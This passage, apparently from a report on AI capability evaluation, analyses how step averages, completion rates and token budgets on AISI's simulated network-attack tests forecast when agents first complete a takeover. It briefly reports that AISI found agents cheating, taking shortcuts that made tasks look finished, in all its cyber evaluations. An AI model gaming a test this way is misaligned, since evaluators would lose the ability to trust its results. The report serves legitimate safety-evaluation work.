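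Both figures also depend on assumptions that the forty runs can't test. One is that the agent has no other route to the goal, which the results of Højmark and colleagues give a reason to doubt. Another is that attempts don't share a hidden cause of success. Suppose that in one series of attempts out of ten, the agent happens to choose an approach that works at every checkpoint, and that in the other nine it fails at all of them. Tests from fresh starts would show a 10% success rate at each checkpoint. For a task with two checkpoints, an evaluator who multiplied these rates would predict a 1% chance of completion in two attempts, but the real chance would be 10%.

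### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The best public record of a first completion comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network that an agent has to take over in 32 steps, starting with some access. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders and setting off alarms carries no penalty, so it is easier to attack than a well-protected real one.

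AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the April 2026 results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten runs.

Completions soon became more common. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one run in ten. By then the most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two best results were six and seven completions out of ten.

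The average number of steps completed was rising before any model finished the task. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes as about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. That suggests averages of roughly 11 steps for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, 16 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 22 for Mythos Preview in April. Neither Opus model completed all the steps, while Mythos Preview did so in three in ten attempts. Completions alone would have shown no change between the two Opus models, although the average step count rose by about the same amount from each model to the next.

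Ten runs per model is a small sample, however. If three completions fell at random among the 20 runs of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, all three would belong to the same model about 21% of the time (two-sided Fisher test, p = 0.21). The April results alone were therefore weak evidence that the completion rate had risen. The later version of Mythos Preview had six completions against none for Opus 4.6, which is much stronger evidence (p = 0.01). The improvement from three to six completions between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be chance (p = 0.37).

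The step averages are also imprecise. If all the steps are equally hard, the number of steps completed in a single run has a standard deviation of about 11, so the difference between two averages of ten runs each has a standard error of about five. The six-step gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is only slightly larger than this error. The real runs may have varied less, for example if many stopped at the same difficult step.

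First completions also need checking by hand, because an agent that takes a shortcut can appear to have finished a task when it hasn't. AISI reported on its blog in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### What the step averages implied

The average number of steps an agent finishes before its first failure can be used to estimate p, and p^n then gives the completion rate. The calculations below, which are not AISI's, assume that the 32 steps come in a fixed order and are equally hard. An average of 16 steps requires a p of about 95.3%, which gives a completion rate (p^32) of about 22%. For an average of 22 steps, p is 97.6% and the completion rate is 46%.

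| Model | Average steps | Completion rate if steps are equally hard | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models, July | 28.5 | 80% | 6 and 7 of 10 (two best results) |

None of these gaps is surprising on its own. An agent with a true completion rate of 22% would fail all ten runs about 9% of the time. But every model completed fewer runs than the formula implies, which suggests that the formula overestimates completion rates on this test.

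The failed runs also suggest that the later steps were harder. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps over its ten runs. The three runs that finished account for 96 of those steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18. By the same calculation, Kimi K3's nine failed runs averaged about 15. Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its runs and averaged 16. The formula, which assumes that the steps are equally hard, predicts that failed runs would average only about 12 steps for Opus 4.6 and 13 for Mythos Preview.

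These averages also weaken the case for partial progress as a warning. Most of the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 comes from the three runs that Mythos Preview finished. In its other runs, it got only about two steps further than Opus 4.6. Kimi K3's failed runs ended slightly earlier than Opus 4.6's, yet Kimi K3 finished once and Opus 4.6 never did. An evaluator who saw only the failed runs could not have told which of the three models could finish.

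### When the last steps are the hard ones

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later of the 32 steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge than the earlier ones. Suppose, for example, that an agent gets each of the first 16 steps right 99% of the time and each of the last 16 right 90% of the time. It would complete about 21 steps on average. From that average, the equal-step formula would estimate a completion rate of 41%, but the true rate is 0.99^16 × 0.90^16, or 16%.

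Without an assumption about the steps, the same average number of completed steps can correspond to very different completion rates, as with the partial scores on OSWorld 2.0. An agent that averages 16 steps may never finish or may finish half its runs, so an evaluator has to look at where each run stopped.

Early progress can be misleading. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 went on to average 16 steps. AISI adds that step counts alone don't show why a model stalls. It may lack the skill for one particular step (an obstacle, in the previous section's terms), or it may be unable to sustain a long piece of work (a rising hazard rate).

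AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", includes industrial control systems as well as ordinary office computers. Mythos Preview failed to finish it in April, but the model got stuck in the office part, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show any weakness with industrial systems. The following month, AISI reported that the later version of the model had finished three of ten runs.

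The milestone method is useful in this situation. If AISI had also started Mythos Preview at the beginning of the industrial part, with the office part complete, it could have measured in April whether anything later would stop the model. A high success rate from there would have meant that only one obstacle was preventing a full completion, and that the next version might finish as soon as it got past it.

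*UK AISI / CAISI* also used a test in which an obstacle near the end does seem to hold a model back. ExploitBench gives agents 41 known software flaws and awards credit for each stage they reach in exploiting them. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the credit, up from 24% for GLM-5.2, but it didn't reach the most serious stage on any flaw. The leading models reached that stage on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3's higher score shows that it did better in the earlier stages, but is little help in predicting how soon a successor would reach the last one.

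### How early the warning comes

If the steps were equally hard, an evaluator could calculate how much warning the step average gives. In the next table, the error per step again halves every six months. The "first completion" is the point at which an evaluator who runs the agent ten times is more likely than not to see at least one success, which requires a completion rate of about 6.7%.

| Average steps, out of 32 | Completion rate | Chance of a success in ten runs | Timing relative to the first completion |
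|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8 months before |
| 8 | 2.5% | 23% | 3 months before |
| 10.6 | 6.7% | 50% | the same time |
| 16 | 22% | 91% | 5 months after |

On these assumptions, partial progress gives useful warning while the agent is still failing in the first quarter of the task. By the time it averages 16 steps, or halfway, it should already have finished a few runs, so a laboratory that waited until then to prepare would be too late.

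The first completion came several months later than the equal-step formula would have predicted. Predicting it too early is a safer error than predicting it too late. Opus 4.5 got to about step 11 and Opus 4.6 to about step 16. An evaluator using the formula would have expected Opus 4.6, and perhaps Opus 4.5, to finish, but neither did, and Mythos Preview was the first to finish.

The milestone method's estimates, by contrast, were too low in the tests by Højmark and colleagues. An evaluator who uses the step average has to guess how hard the later steps are, and on AISI's network they were apparently harder than the earlier ones. The milestone method measures the later steps directly but misses any route that avoids them. Neither bias is certain to appear on another task. The equal-step formula's estimate would be too low for a task whose hardest steps come first, since an agent that got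 past them would usually finish.

Both also assume that the next model will be like the last one but make fewer errors. That assumption is wrong if a new skill removes an obstacle, as in the example of the missing program. The separate checkpoints could have shown the evaluator that this obstacle was the only one left, but not when a developer would remove it.

### Runs that end because the budget does

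Most evaluators limit the tokens an agent can use to read, reason and act, so a run can also end because the agent reaches that limit. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, and expects that the model would have done better with more tokens. Its average of 22 steps and its three completions are therefore better read as minimums.

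The token limit can determine whether an evaluator sees any completions. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator using a limit of 10 million would have recorded zero completions for every model. Later raising the limit to 100 million would have made completions appear suddenly, even with an unchanged model.

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the tasks for which a laboratory most wants a warning. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a person takes to do it, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Token use grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

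A fixed token limit can also hide how quickly models are improving, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. When AISI raised the limit on its shorter cyber tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, one recent model's time horizon at an 80% success rate rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For models from the past year, the trend in those horizons was about 60% steeper with the higher limit. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from AISI and the company Irregular, had already concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

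An evaluator who counts the steps an agent completes can plot them against the tokens used. A curve that is still rising at the token limit suggests that the agent might have gone further with a larger budget. A curve that flattened long before the limit, as GLM-5.2's did, suggests that more tokens would help less. Pass/fail scoring would not distinguish these cases if the agent never finished the task, because every attempt would score zero.

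More tokens don't always help. On a test of medical conversations, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. It also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection. But the token budgets that matter for cyberattacks are already cheap. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, so ten runs would cost an attacker less than $1,000.
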